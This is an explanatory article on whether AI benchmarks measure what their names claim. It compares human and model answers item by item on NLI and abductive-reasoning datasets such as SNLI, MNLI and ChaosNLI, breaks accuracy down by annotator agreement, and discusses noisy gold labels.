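# Testing what a benchmark measures by comparing human and model answers item by item

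## How can human answers show whether a benchmark measures what its name says?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called *items*, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each item has an official answer, called its *gold label*. A model's *accuracy* is the share of items on which its answer matches the gold label. For many benchmarks, the gold labels come from *annotators*, people who answer items either to supply labels or to provide answers for comparison with a model's.

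A benchmark's *named ability* is the ability its scores should measure according to its name, such as "commonsense reasoning", or the description under it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. But people outside the field mostly care whether a system can do mathematics, for example to file their taxes, rather than how it does on one particular set of problems.

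From here on, "label" means the answer attached to an item, as it does in machine learning, and not the benchmark's name. Either the name or the labels can be wrong without the other being wrong. For example, a set of spelling questions presented as a reasoning test could have a correct label for every item, and a well-designed reasoning test could have many incorrect labels.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonic" to criticize the habit of calling a piece of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believing the name is accurate. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends this criticism to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. Such names naturally lead to headlines like "Computers are getting better than humans at reading."

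### From answers to a claim about ability

In symbols, for a benchmark of N items,

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[aᵢ = gᵢ],

where aᵢ is the model's answer to item i, gᵢ is the gold label, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula refers to the named ability. Somebody has to argue for that connection separately. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide the argument into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the gold label. The claim is whatever people then say about a model's reasoning.

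*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named ability. The idea comes from psychological testing, which uses questionnaires to measure traits, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. A test is valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores, and that interpretation may not hold when the test-taker changes. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that a scale validated on people does not stay valid just because a language model can produce plausible answers to it.

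Human answers to the same items can test two links in this argument. The first is whether the gold label is correct. *Gold agreement* is the share of annotators whose answer to an item matches its gold label. If nine annotators in ten give some other answer, a model's match with the gold label is very weak evidence that it has the ability the benchmark is named for. Low gold agreement matters more when that ability is common sense, because a "correct" answer is then close to what most people would accept. In medicine or algebra, most people can be wrong, so low gold agreement among laypeople might only show that the item is difficult.

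The other link is the reason an item is hard. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways that something other than the tested ability can affect difficulty. Construct-irrelevant difficulty arises when something outside the ability makes a task harder, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail it. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when clues in the format reveal the answer, or when the test-taker already knows the passage. Both can affect language models. A model may get an item wrong because of the answer format, or get it right because the item was in its training data.

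Human answers help estimate *item difficulty*, meaning how likely a given population is to get an item wrong. If models fail mostly on items that people also find hard, it is at least plausible that the same demand causes both to fail. If models fail on items that almost everyone finds trivial, some other feature of those items may be the cause. This evidence is indirect because human answers show which items people miss but not why. A bored annotator, for example, misses items for reasons unrelated to the named ability.

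### Two kinds of inference item

Many experiments that compare people with models use *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for this task. In one pair, the first sentence is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the second is "Some men are playing a sport". All five annotators chose entailment.

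Annotators disagreed on another pair. The first sentence describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the second a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella. Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The gold label is neutral because Bowman and colleagues took any answer with at least three of the five votes, counting the vote of the worker who wrote the pair. They ran this check on about 57,000 pairs. The five votes were unanimous on 58.3% of them, and on 6.8% the majority chose a different label from the writer's. On 2.0% no answer reached three votes, and they excluded those pairs from their experiments.

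Individual votes matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. This somewhat overstates how reliable the labels are, because the same votes determined them. A gold label required three of five votes, so agreement on any item with a gold label was at least 60%. An independent check needs new annotators, and the later dataset ChaosNLI provides a hundred new answers per item.

Annotators can disagree on such items without being careless. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair in which one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the right label is neutral if they may describe different ones. No fixed rule removes the problem. For example, if annotators must always assume a single event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch.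 Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having workers treat both sentences as captions for one photograph, but they did not claim to have removed it.

The second kind of item is *abductive NLI*, introduced in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019). Abduction is inference to the most likely explanation. Each item gives two observations, one earlier and one later, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. The task is to choose the hypothesis that explains it better. In one example, Carl goes to a store desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and later he leaves very frustrated. The first hypothesis is that the cashier was rude, and the second is that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. The gold label is the second hypothesis.

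This item is meant to be hard because Carl's frustration, taken alone, fits a rude cashier better than it fits the details of a store's stock. Only someone who combines the frustration with what Carl came for will prefer the tortillas. A model that gets the item wrong because it weighs the two observations separately is failing at what the benchmark's name describes.

It is less clear whether the other items are hard in the same way, because of how Bhagavatula and colleagues chose them. They asked workers to write a plausible explanation, then had workers make it implausible by changing at most five words. For each story, they kept a pair of the resulting explanations that was hard for BERT, an early language model, to tell apart. This filter lowered BERT's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, from over 88%. It selects items that are hard for a model without checking why they are hard.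 In some of the remaining pairs, one explanation will be subtly better, and in others the two may be about equally good. Human answers help separate these cases, because people given time ought to agree on the better explanation in the first kind of pair and stay divided over the second.

### What an average hides

Suppose one person and two models answer the same ten items.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
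|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Model A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Model B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 70% |

The person, Model A and Model B each answer seven of the ten items correctly, so they tie on a leaderboard. Model A misses the same three items as the person. Model B misses three items that the person gets right, so the person and Model B are both correct on only four items.

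If nine more people answer the items and nearly all of them give the first person's answers to items 1, 2 and 3, the gold labels on those items start to look doubtful. Without those items, the first person and Model A each score seven out of seven, and Model B scores four out of seven, or 57%. If the nine others instead all match the gold labels on items 1 to 3, then the first person and Model A made mistakes on the same items, and the key is fine. The original three averages are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine whether the key or the answers are wrong.

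Ten items are far too few to support a conclusion. If two answerers each miss three of the ten at random, they will have no misses in common 29% of the time (35 of the 120 possible placements). A reliable comparison needs many items and a measure, such as *error consistency*, that compares the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance.

### How often benchmarks come with this evidence

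Most benchmark papers do not report even a human average. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts code these using a questionnaire. They report that 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. This figure is 146 out of the 451 answers in their codebook, which has six more answers than there were papers; dividing by 445 gives 32.8%. The difference is small, and pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed on this question only about 80% of the time, so the data support only a rough estimate of about a third.

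That third overstates how much human data is available for an item-by-item comparison, because the review counted any paper that presented a human baseline, even a single average. Bean and colleagues also found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, but this figure is less reliable because paired reviewers gave the same answer in only 54% of cases. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, and it may not describe those well.

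*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who reports a benchmark score should by default release the items, the test conditions, and each model response with its score. Every evaluation already produces this data, but most evaluators discard it once they have the average score. To show that releasing it is workable, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

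Model responses alone can show that a benchmark's name doesn't fit its content well. One test in the archive, Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark, is named "basic deduction." A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers sorted roughly a thousand such items into groups, putting items together when the same models tended to get them right. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, nearly all the "wolf" items into another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items into a third. If the scores depended only on deduction, the groups should have been unrelated to the animal in the answer, so part of what separates the models seems to be which animal each tends to name. A person who works through the deduction has no reason to find "wolf" items different from "sheep" items, and researchers could check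 this with human answers.

The same data can flag individual items. An item's *discrimination* is the correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on all the others. It should be positive, but on some items of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it is near zero or negative, meaning that models with higher scores on the other items did no better on these, or did worse. A wrong gold label or an ambiguous question could produce this pattern. The correlation cannot show which is the cause, and a few dozen human answers would help more with that than results from another hundred models.

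Critics object that publishing items and responses makes the test more likely to leak into training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access or delay the release, and that open records make leaks easier to detect. The reply seems sound, but each of these restrictions also delays or limits the outside checking that the proposal is meant to allow. A larger problem for comparing human and model answers is that the proposal's list of things to release includes model responses but not human ones.

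*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends that benchmark builders publish every annotator's individual answers, so that others can recompute human performance with a different metric or compare the best annotators with the worst. For Abductive NLI, Bhagavatula and colleagues report a human accuracy of 91.4%, based on a majority vote among three workers. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, later gave 160 of the items to individuals, who averaged 78.8%. If people err independently of one another, a three-way vote can raise 78.8% to at most 88.4%, so voting could account for most of the gap. The rest might come from the choice of items or Arthur's instruction to answer quickly. With the original workers' separate answers, anyone could compute the individual average on the full test set and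 see how much the vote raised it.

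## How is accuracy broken down by human agreement?

When many people have answered each item separately, an evaluator can report a model's accuracy at each level of human agreement instead of as a single figure. A model that scores 80% overall might score 95% on the two-thirds of items that people agree about and 50% on the third that they dispute. Another model might score 80% on both groups. The second model misses many more items that almost anybody would get right, so its score is harder to describe as a measure of "commonsense reasoning".

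Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, applied this idea on a large scale. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, holds 464,500 answers, 100 for each of 4,645 inference items. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Have many people answer every item, without seeing the gold label or one another's answers.
2. For each item, work out the *human label distribution*, which is the share of annotators who chose each possible answer. From it, compute the gold agreement, the label entropy, or both.
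3. Sort the items into bins, from high agreement to low.
4. Report the model's accuracy in each bin, along with the number of items there.

*Label entropy* measures how spread out the answers are. If pₖ is the share of annotators who chose answer k, then

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and an answer nobody chose adds zero. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when all answers are equally common. The maximum is 1 bit with two options and log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, with three. The base of the logarithm only changes the units, but readers need to know it to compare studies. The formula in Nie and colleagues' paper leaves the base out, and the documentation for the dataset, *Chaos NLI* (2020), gives it as 2.

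Items with different numbers of options need separate bins. An entropy of 0.95 bits can mean a 63–37 split on a two-option item or a much milder 76–20–4 split on a three-option item. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) reports both entropy and a simpler measure, the *majority margin*, which is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. Items with a tie for the most common answer have no majority label. The study found 28 of these among ChaosNLI's three-option items and excluded them from any analysis that needed a majority.

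The evaluator also has to choose where to divide the items into bins. Nie and colleagues used five bins with about the same number of items in each. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, divided ChaosNLI into thirds by entropy and sampled the same number of items from each. Bins of equal size give every accuracy figure similar precision, but the cut points then depend on the dataset. In ChaosNLI, the most disputed fifth starts at 0.760 bits among two-option items and at 1.206 bits among three-option items.

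The item counts matter because overall accuracy is the average of the bin accuracies, weighted by bin size. *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Allen, Polat and Groth, 2024) reports the item count and accuracy of each bin for a GPT-4 system that judged whether short machine-written definitions, paraphrases and translations were hallucinations. Five people judged each text, and the majority answer was the gold label. The error counts below are calculated from the other two columns.

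| Votes for and against the gold label | Items | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 145 | 62.1% | 55 |
| 4–1 | 171 | 85.4% | 25 |
| 5–0 | 183 | 92.9% | 13 |
| All | 499 | 81.4% | 93 |

Items with a 3–2 vote make up 29% of the set but 59% of the errors. If the organizers had kept only texts with unanimous votes, the same system would have scored 92.9% instead of 81.4%.

### When people agree with each other but not with the gold label

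One SNLI item in ChaosNLI describes a woman wearing headphones and sitting on a bench. The second sentence is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, so that became the gold label. When Nie and colleagues asked 100 new people, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. Presumably most of them reasoned that she could be listening to a podcast, or to nothing.

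Gold agreement on this item is 7%. Its entropy is

H = −(0.93 × log₂ 0.93 + 0.07 × log₂ 0.07) ≈ 0.097 + 0.269 ≈ 0.37 bits,

which puts it in the fifth of ChaosNLI's three-option items with the *least* disagreement. People agree strongly with one another about the headphones, and what they agree on is that the gold label is wrong. Entropy can't register this, because it would be exactly the same if 93 people had chosen entailment and 7 neutral.

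In another SNLI item, the first sentence describes a person gliding on a huge parachute at sunrise, and the second says the person is falling to safety. The gold label is again entailment. The new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, so gold agreement is 50% and entropy is 1 bit.

A made-up benchmark of 100 two-option items shows how much the choice of split can matter. On 80 items, 93% of people choose the gold label, on ten only 7% do, and on the last ten half do. Model A gives the more popular answer wherever there is one and gets half of the evenly divided items right. Model B does the same, except that it gives the gold label on the ten items where that label is unpopular.

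| Items | Gold agreement | Entropy (bits) | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 93% | 0.37 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.37 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | | | 85 | 95 |

An entropy split combines the first two rows. Model A then scores 80 out of 90 (89%) on the items people agree about, and seems to have some trouble with easy items. A gold-agreement split shows that all ten misses are on items whose gold label nearly everyone rejects. Model B's ten-point lead comes entirely from the same ten items. Model B may have seen the answers in training, or it may have picked up the habits of whoever wrote the labels. But if the benchmark tests medicine and the annotators are laypeople, the gold labels may be right and Model B's lead may be real.

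If the evaluator rescored everything against the majority answer, Model A would rise to 100% on the agreed items and Model B would fall to 89%. Accuracy by entropy is therefore hard to interpret unless the report specifies which label counts as correct.

Allen and colleagues' table can't show a headphones item, because the gold label and the agreement figure come from the same five votes, as they did in SNLI's original check.

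A related problem arises when evaluators report results only on undisputed items. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a test of recognizing data-center hardware in photographs, includes results on 782 images whose human labels agreed. Qwen3.5 scores 80.4% on them and Gemma 3 scores 73.3%. A human annotator necessarily scores 100% because the selection removed every image on which annotators differed, so the 20-point gap between Qwen3.5 and people on this subset doesn't measure a human advantage.

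### How many people have to answer each item

An agreement share from a few annotators estimates the share in the population they come from. If the true share is p and n annotators answer independently, the estimate's standard error, or typical chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true share of 0.8, this is about 0.18 with five annotators and 0.04 with a hundred.

An error of 0.18 is large enough to put many items in the wrong bin. If 80% of all people would choose the gold label on a two-option item, a panel of five will be unanimous for that label 33% of the time, split 4–1 for it 41% and split 3–2 for it 20%. In the remaining 6% of cases, the majority will choose the other answer. With a hundred annotators, the observed share choosing the gold label will usually be between 72% and 88%.

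Small panels also make people seem to agree more than they do. The item's true entropy is 0.72 bits, but the entropy computed from five answers averages 0.55, mostly because many panels happen to be unanimous. So entropies from studies with different numbers of annotators aren't directly comparable.

If the gold label is fixed in advance, items that land in the wrong agreement bin by chance make the bins' accuracies look more alike than they should. If the gold label comes from the same small panel, there is also an opposite effect. When 60% of people support one answer, a five-person panel will still favor the other 32% of the time, and a model that gives the more widely accepted answer will be marked wrong. Most of these cases fall in the 3–2 bin and lower its accuracy. Allen and colleagues' 62.1% probably includes some of them.

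### How ChaosNLI chose its items and annotators

ChaosNLI has three parts. One is the whole development set of Abductive NLI, 1,532 items that researchers use to test a model while building it. The other two are 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, a similar dataset whose sentences come from many kinds of writing and speech. For these two parts, Nie and colleagues took only items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had chosen the gold label.

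The items in ChaosNLI were chosen to study disagreement, so the dataset can't show how common disagreement is in SNLI or MNLI as a whole. A pilot study collected 50 answers to each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31 bits, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use the common method of detecting careless annotators by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. Instead they made a pool of easy check items. For each one, more than 95% of about 50 people had given the same answer. New workers had to get five of these right to start, and then practiced on 10 to 12 more with corrections. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check. The system blocked anyone who fell below 75% on the checks or missed four in a row. For the SNLI and MNLI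 items, 39.9% of workers failed the entry test and the later checks blocked 14.1%. The figures for the abductive items were 7.4% and 1.3%.

These controls limited carelessness but didn't remove it. Workers who stayed averaged around 92% on the easy checks, and the median time per item was between 10 and 13 seconds. An error rate of several percent could by itself explain the seven "entailment" answers to the headphones item. Workers were also told to pick the best category even when uncertain, so hesitant and confident answers count equally.

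### What the ChaosNLI bins showed

Nie and colleagues trained nine models, including several versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa, on each task and then tested them. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the bins with the most human agreement to about 50% in the bins with the least. In the lowest-agreement bin, most models scored 60% or lower, both on the abductive items and on the others.

Random guessing achieves an accuracy of 0.5 on two-option items. On three-option items, 0.5 is above chance, but always giving the most common label can score higher because the labels are unevenly distributed. For example, answering "neutral" to every SNLI item in ChaosNLI would match the new majority on 53.7% of them. The mix of labels may differ between bins, so an evaluator should report the accuracy of this most-common-label baseline for each bin alongside the model's accuracy.

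The abductive bins are the easiest to interpret, because with two options the entropy gives the share of people who chose the more popular one. The cut points of 0.141, 0.242, 0.436 and 0.760 bits correspond to 98, 96, 91 and 78 people out of 100 choosing the same hypothesis, so at least 91% of people agreed on roughly three-fifths of the items. Most pairs have an answer that people converge on within seconds, even though the filter Bhagavatula and colleagues used kept explanations that BERT could not easily tell apart, which might have left many pairs with no better answer. It did leave some, including a story about a girl in a classroom and a bully who interrupts her, which divided people exactly 50–50.

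Nie and colleagues don't specify which labels they used to calculate accuracy in each bin. They report overall accuracy under both the old gold labels and the new majority labels from 100 people per item, which differ on about a quarter of the SNLI items and nearly a third of the MNLI items. They describe predictions in the most disputed bin as little more than random guesses at the majority opinion, which suggests they used the new labels.

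If that reading is right, the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 isn't evidence about the old gold labels. A model that answered "neutral" to the headphones item would count as correct, in the bin with the most agreement, even though the original benchmark would mark it wrong. Accuracy under the old labels, split by gold agreement, would show how often the original benchmark marks such answers wrong. Anybody can compute it, since the released files include both labels, the counts of all 100 answers and the models' predictions.

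Nie and colleagues conclude that the models had nearly solved the items with high agreement, and that most of the common errors on SNLI, MNLI and Abductive NLI are on items with low agreement. The data support this fairly directly for Abductive NLI, because ChaosNLI covers the full development set. For SNLI and MNLI, the conclusion requires extrapolating to the items with four or five matching original votes, which ChaosNLI leaves out.

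### Larger language models on the same items

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with six language models, including three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models had no special training for inference items and saw only a few examples in the prompt. The paper's accuracy figures by entropy use the new majority label.

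In all three parts of ChaosNLI, the 405-billion-parameter model's accuracy was often close to the maximum where people agreed and clearly fell as their answers spread out. The 8-billion-parameter model's trend was weaker, with similar accuracy in some of the bins. It scored 51.0% on the MNLI items, where answering "entailment" every time would score 46.3%, and a model that is close to guessing everywhere has little accuracy to lose. Its weaker trend therefore doesn't mean that it coped better with disagreement. As a model gets better at the items people agree about, its accuracy should fall more steeply across the bins.

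Replacing the old gold labels with the new majorities raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7% on the MNLI items, from 64.6% to 67.3% on SNLI and from 85.5% to 86.1% on the abductive items. The other models were less consistent. The 70-billion-parameter version gained almost ten points on MNLI and lost about two on SNLI.

Madaan and colleagues also read 40 MNLI items that the largest model got wrong, and found at least some ambiguity in every one. In one item, the first sentence is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the second says annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but the model and 31 of the 100 people in ChaosNLI answered neutral. In another, the first sentence says the speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's, and the second says the speaker expected to like Liddy's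 campaign the best. The gold label is neutral, but the model and 66 of the 100 people chose entailment.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people who look for ambiguity in an item they know a model missed will often find some, and Madaan and colleagues don't report reading a matching sample of correct answers. They do point out that correct answers can be doubtful too. On one item, the model earned a point for "contradiction", which 40 people chose, although 48 chose "entailment". Both errors quoted above come from ChaosNLI, where the original annotators split three to two on every MNLI item. If the rest of the 40 errors came from there as well, the items were ambiguous regardless of how the model answered. A better test would mix items the model got right and wrong, hide which are which, and ask several readers to rate how ambiguous each one is.

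### Splitting by question instead of by item

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used a coarser split to test multimodal models, which accept images or video as well as text. They used 300 TikTok posts related to a 2024 state election in Saxony, all of which TikTok had removed. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each post.

Ruiz and colleagues sorted the questions, rather than the individual posts, by how well annotators agreed. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two questions passed their threshold of 0.667: whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned the Saxon election or regional politics (0.74). Three fell below it: whether a post entertained through things like parody or provocation (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48) and whether it encouraged reflection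 (0.38).

The results are more mixed than their conclusion that larger models tend to do best when people agree and often fall behind medium-sized models when people disagree. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model had no lead on the two agreed questions. Its F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were 0.95 and 0.74, compared with 0.95 and 0.76 for the 12-billion-parameter model. On the disputed questions, the 12-billion model's answers were clearly closer to the human label distribution for intolerance and entertainment, and the two models were almost level on reflection. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL family, the largest model was best on both agreed questions and on two of the three disputed ones. It lost only on intolerance, to a much smaller model.

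Disagreement may not explain even that reversal. The two groups of questions ask about different things, and Ruiz and colleagues scored one by F1 against the majority answer and the other by distance from the human label distribution. A model could drop in the ranking because it is bad at recognizing intolerance, or because it gives the same answer on every run, which the distance score penalizes when people are divided. To isolate the effect of disagreement, an evaluator could use only the question about intolerance and apply the same score to posts on which annotators agreed and posts on which they didn't.

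### Scoring a model against a held-out person

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) split individual texts by human agreement, using different people to sort the texts and to score the models. They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), coded 100 texts per study. Nakamura, Tan and Yean also coded the texts themselves, following the same written instructions as the models and without discussing difficult cases.

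For each text, Nakamura and colleagues held out one person's answer and compared the other two. They counted the text as clear if those two agreed and ambiguous if they disagreed. They scored every model against the held-out answer, then repeated this for each person and averaged the results. In the seven studies with higher human reliability, average agreement between the models and the held-out person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven studies, it fell from about 0.81 to 0.65.

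On an ambiguous text, the other two people disagree and there are only two possible answers, so the held-out person is always part of a two-to-one majority. An accuracy of 0.66 means that the models sided with that majority about two times in three, and with the lone dissenter the rest of the time. On clear texts, the held-out person is sometimes the dissenter, which lowers the models' accuracy there to 0.89. A rough calculation from the published agreement rates puts the models' agreement with people at around 0.93 on texts where all three gave the same answer. The difference between unanimous and divided texts is therefore probably somewhat larger than the reported one.

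A panel of three still gives only a rough measure of how much people agree. If 80% of people would say yes to a text, a panel of three will split on it 48% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also grouped the studies by Krippendorff's alpha, which can be low when one answer is rare, so the "higher reliability" group doesn't always contain the studies whose coders agreed more often. A study about commercial issues went into the lower group with an alpha of 0.37, although pairs of coders agreed on 90% of texts, while a study about gun control went into the higher group with an alpha of 0.41 and only 72% agreement.

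The models also disagreed with one another more often on the texts that divided people. In the higher-reliability studies, two randomly drawn model answers to the same text differed about 7.5% of the time when the three people were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different task. Agreement between people and models was highest on the confident cases, with a median alpha of 0.42, and dropped sharply when ambiguous cases were included.

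An experiment by Nakamura and colleagues suggests that the level of human agreement on an item depends partly on the instructions, although Nie and colleagues call it an intrinsic property of the item. Three coders had agreed poorly when identifying discussion of an adversary's domestic politics, so Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases. The coders and the models then coded the same texts again. Alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had written the new rules themselves, so some of that increase may come from a shared understanding that the rules don't convey. But that shared understanding can't explain why most of the recent models also moved closer to the human answers. Two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

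Agreement also depends on who answers. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers and gave each 20 texts from one study. One group followed the clarified rules for the task about an adversary's politics, and the rest followed the original instructions for their study. The workers agreed with the three coders less than the language models did. An evaluator who changes the instructions or recruits a different kind of annotator would need to collect new answers, because items may move to a different agreement bin.

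## Why does accuracy fall on items that people dispute?

At least four things could explain the drop. The gold label may be unreliable because it came from a handful of people who happened to favor the less popular answer. The annotators may have been careless. The item may be ambiguous or leave out something people need to know. Or the item may have one right answer but be hard enough that some people miss it.

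These explanations have different consequences for construct validity. An unreliable label makes the benchmark count good answers as wrong, whereas a model that misses a hard item may lack what the benchmark is meant to test. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and argues that problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different remedies, depending on their source.

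Each explanation makes its own predictions about what happens when people answer again.

| Explanation | A large new panel | One person asked twice | A person shown others' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable gold label | Often has a different majority | Repeats the answer | Stands by it |
| Careless annotators | Mostly agrees, with scattered slips | Often changes the answer | Takes back the slip |
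| Ambiguous item | Splits again in similar proportions | Repeats the answer, or wavers between readings | Stands by it, and may accept another answer too |
| Hard item, one right answer | Splits, though experts mostly agree | Repeats the answer, unless guessing | Often switches to the right answer |

### How a small panel lowers everyone's score

Suppose 55% of people favor answer A on a two-option item, and the gold label is the majority answer of five people picked at random. The label will be B if three, four or all five of them choose B:

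P(label is B) = 10 × 0.45³ × 0.55² + 5 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55 + 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.276 + 0.113 + 0.018 ≈ 0.41.

So a model that always gives the answer most people favor would score 59% on such items, 84% on items where 70% of people agree, and 99% where 90% do. Its measured accuracy would fall as disagreement rises, even though its answers always match the majority opinion.

Noisy labels also hide differences between models. If a model gives the majority answer with probability a, and the gold label is wrong with probability r regardless of what the model does, then on two-option items

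measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + a(1 − 2r).

The term (1 − a)r is the credit a model gets when its answer and the label are both wrong. With r at 0.41, a model with a true accuracy of 100% scores 59% and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 56%, so a 20-point difference in true accuracy becomes a difference of less than four points in score.

The risk of a wrong label is greater for items known to have split three to two. If a share p of people favor A, a 3–2 vote for A and a 3–2 vote for B occur in the ratio p³(1 − p)² to p²(1 − p)³, which simplifies to p to 1 − p. The label is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p, or 45% of the time when 55% of people favor A. ChaosNLI took its SNLI and MNLI items from this group.

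### What the second panel showed

When Nie and colleagues collected 100 new answers per item, the majority answer changed on 24.97% of the SNLI items, 31.77% of the MNLI items and 10.64% of the abductive items. Chance alone could produce the SNLI and MNLI rates if about 70% to 75% of people typically favor the more popular answer, so those rates don't show that the original annotators were careless. The abductive items had only one original label each but, unlike the others, weren't picked for disagreement. The changed labels make up 3.78% of the full SNLI development set and 5.08% of the full MNLI development set. These are minimums, because nobody re-annotated the remaining items.

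Chance could even explain the item about the woman with headphones. If 7% of people would choose entailment, three of five random people will do so only 0.3% of the time. But one of the five votes came from the person who wrote the item. If the writer meant it as entailment, only two of the other four had to agree, and the probability rises to 2.5%. A development set of about 10,000 items could contain quite a few cases like this.

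Nie and colleagues then recruited a second panel, with no members from the first, and collected 100 more answers per item for 200 random items from each part. They scored this panel's majority answers as if they came from a model. The table compares the panel with RoBERTa-large, one of the best of their nine models.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Panel, old labels | RoBERTa-large, old labels | Panel, new labels | RoBERTa-large, new labels |
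|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive NLI | 88.5% | 85.3% | 97% | 83.7% |
| SNLI | 77.5% | 74.9% | 94% | 78.7% |
| MNLI | 66% | 67.4% | 86% | 63.5% |

On the MNLI part, RoBERTa-large scores level with people against the old labels but 22.5 points behind them against the new labels. The gap doesn't show up with the old labels because nearly a third of them differ from the majority answer, so anyone who consistently gives that answer can't score much above 68%.

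RoBERTa-large reached about the same score with a different mix of right and wrong answers. It matched the old labels on 3.9% more of the items than it matched the new ones, so on at least about 60 of the 1,599 items, its answer was correct under the old labels but differed from the new majority's. Someone who saw only the old scores might have concluded that the model understood these sentences as well as people do and that the remaining errors were only noise.

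The panel's scores come from 200 items, so they have a standard error of about three points. The tie on the old labels is therefore approximate, but the gap on the new ones is much too large to be chance. The panel's score is for the majority answer of 100 people, and an individual would usually do worse. Because both panels passed the same tests and followed the same instructions, the 86% shows that the majority answer is reproducible, not that it is correct. As Harvey and colleagues point out, annotators can agree while misinterpreting a concept in the same way.

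Random noise in the old labels doesn't fully explain the MNLI results. If the old labels were just noisier versions of the new ones, switching to the new labels should raise any reasonably good model's score. All nine models' scores rose on SNLI but fell on MNLI. One possible reason is that the models had trained on labels collected in the old way and had learned habits of the original annotators that the new annotators didn't share. The largest Llama model that Madaan and colleagues tested, which had no such training, gained 5.7 points from the same switch.

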